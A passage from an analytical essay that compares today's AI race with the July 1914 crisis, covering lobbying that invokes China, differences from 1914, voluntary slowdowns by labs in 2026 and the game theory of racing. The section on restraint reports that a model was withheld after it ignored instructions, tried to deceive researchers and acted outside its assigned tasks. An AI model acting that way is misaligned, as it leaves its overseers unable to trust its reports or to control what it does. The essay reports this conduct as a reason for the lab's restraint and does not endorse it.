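The 1914 case supports her view on openness. A reliable count of German troop trains would have calmed Joffre's fear of a secret mobilization. The case gives less support to her hope for better forecasts. Without information about the secret plan to seize Liège, a forecasting system could not have shown Sazonov that German mobilization meant an immediate attack.

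Speed is the weakest part of Kreps's argument. A government that wants to arrive first has a reason to hide what it is doing, and Kreps concedes that a state which opened up alone might put itself at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy. Brundage's evidence suggests that companies in a hurry also spend less time on testing. If openness and speed conflict, openness seems worth more, since a short murky period is of little use if companies rushed the system that arrives at the end of it.

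Faits accomplis are the mechanism with the least evidence. An AI equivalent of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia would be a secret project that a state revealed only when its rivals could no longer catch up. Nobody has done this. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download is a smaller version, because nobody can take it back and the least cautious developer makes the choice for everyone. But it also gives away much of the developer's lead, so it is a poor way to win a race.

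### Who gains from the belief

Snyder argued that Europe's general staffs favored the offensive partly because it protected their budgets and independence. The AI race would repeat this pattern only if organizations that gain from the idea of a decisive race promoted it and governments relied on them for advice. Both have happened to some extent in the United States.

Transformer traces the lobbying back to 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm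 Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, using it to argue for measures ranging from data centers to looser copyright rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry.

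The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America had to win the "AI War." His company had won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. Less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage.

The companies have their own reasons, and may well believe them. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In June 2026 he cited the hacking ability of one of Anthropic's models as proof that AI had become a tool of "national strategic consequence." Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,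 which Altman and Brockman published in November 2026, also gives commercial reasons, namely that competition brings progress, offers people a choice and keeps power from concentrating in one place.

Snyder's officers also mostly believed what they said, so sincerity doesn't prove much. The same belief leads companies to support opposite policies, which is more revealing. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that America can win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's proposed way to win also suits its own interests, just as the French doctrine of attack suited officers who wanted longer military service.

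Mueller adds a danger that Snyder would recognize. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because this frightens the country behind. But he notes that American companies have strong incentives to exaggerate, since bold claims attract investors, and that the government has relatively little influence over what they say.

Transformer has interests too. Its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups whose ideas shaped the chip restrictions, as the article discloses. The parallel with the general staffs is incomplete. The German staff had a near monopoly on knowledge of its war plan, whereas AI companies contradict one another, and outside testers and academic critics can contradict them. No one has shown that an AI company tampered with evidence about the race, as the German planners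 did with their war game.

### What is different now

The most important difference is that nothing in AI development forces leaders to choose as quickly as they did in late July 1914, when ministers worried about delays of a few days at most. Companies measure their leads in months, and Mueller expects that armies and economies would need more than a few years to make full use of AGI. A president who hears that China is ahead has time to check the report. Rapid self-improvement could shorten these periods, but even then a government would have more time than Sazonov had on July 30.

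Another difference from 1914 is that a country that cuts corners on AI may be in danger from its own product. States that overestimated the offensive were in danger from their neighbors' armies and from the failure of their own attacks. The AI danger gives rivals a common interest that the general staffs never had, because neither China nor the United States would be better off if the other's system escaped control. It also gives the leading country a selfish reason to slow down.

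Companies are competing as well as states, which raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others. In Armstrong's model, more competitors generally mean more risk, and a company may worry more about its next round of funding than about peace. But companies do not command armies, governments can regulate them, and their employees can object in public. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nothing like this happened in 1914, when generals were urging ministers to hurry.

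Finally, people can check some of their beliefs during the AI race. With each new model, they can see roughly how far ahead its maker is and how soon others catch up, whereas the general staffs could learn whether their plans worked only by going to war. The check is incomplete because companies keep their newest systems internal for a while.

### Restraint in 2026

At least one AI company has been willing to slow down, which nobody should have been if the race worked like the last days of July 1914. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short of the company's safety standards. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers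 and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, so it gave something up by canceling the release, but the loss was limited because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared standards.

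On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

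The shelved model is better evidence than the proposals, which require no sacrifice until other companies accept them. Still, the proposals show that the laboratories' leaders understand the problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the laboratories see a need to slow down, but none thinks it can do so alone.

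The governments of 1914 were in a similar position in one respect, since each said it would rather not mobilize if the others did not. The AI companies have had months to discuss their problem, and they have identified the need for a way to verify that the others have slowed down too, but they do not have one yet.

### The racers' reply

People who favor racing can answer that the comparison with 1914 matters little if the advantage is real. A country that ignores a real decisive advantage could lose its independence, whereas one that prepares for an imaginary advantage mostly wastes money. Although the generals of 1914 were wrong about many things, the physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 were right to take the threat seriously.

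This is a good argument, and it can hold even for a country that strongly doubts AI will give the winner a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that one country racing alone runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the risk is 25 percent if two countries race, and that losing to a decisive advantage would cost a country 80 percent of what it has. If the country races, it still has a 30 percent chance of losing. If it alone holds back, its rival is sure to win. With these numbers, racing is the better choice if the country thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above 20 percent.

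But the calculation assumes that the rival will race regardless. If both countries would hold back, each keeps everything it has and avoids the catastrophe. That is better than racing alone at a 15 percent risk, unless dominating the other country would be worth a great deal. The choice then resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

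In work for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing is still its best option after rivals have reacted. Showing that such an advantage is possible establishes only the first claim. If the third is false, the two sides may race for years and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more dangerous weapons.

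The fourth claim depends heavily on China. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through Chinese industry, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. This suggests that the Chinese government was not racing for a decisive advantage when it made those plans. The evidence can't show what China would do if the United States slowed down, or if Chinese leaders came to believe what American officials have said about what the winner would gain.
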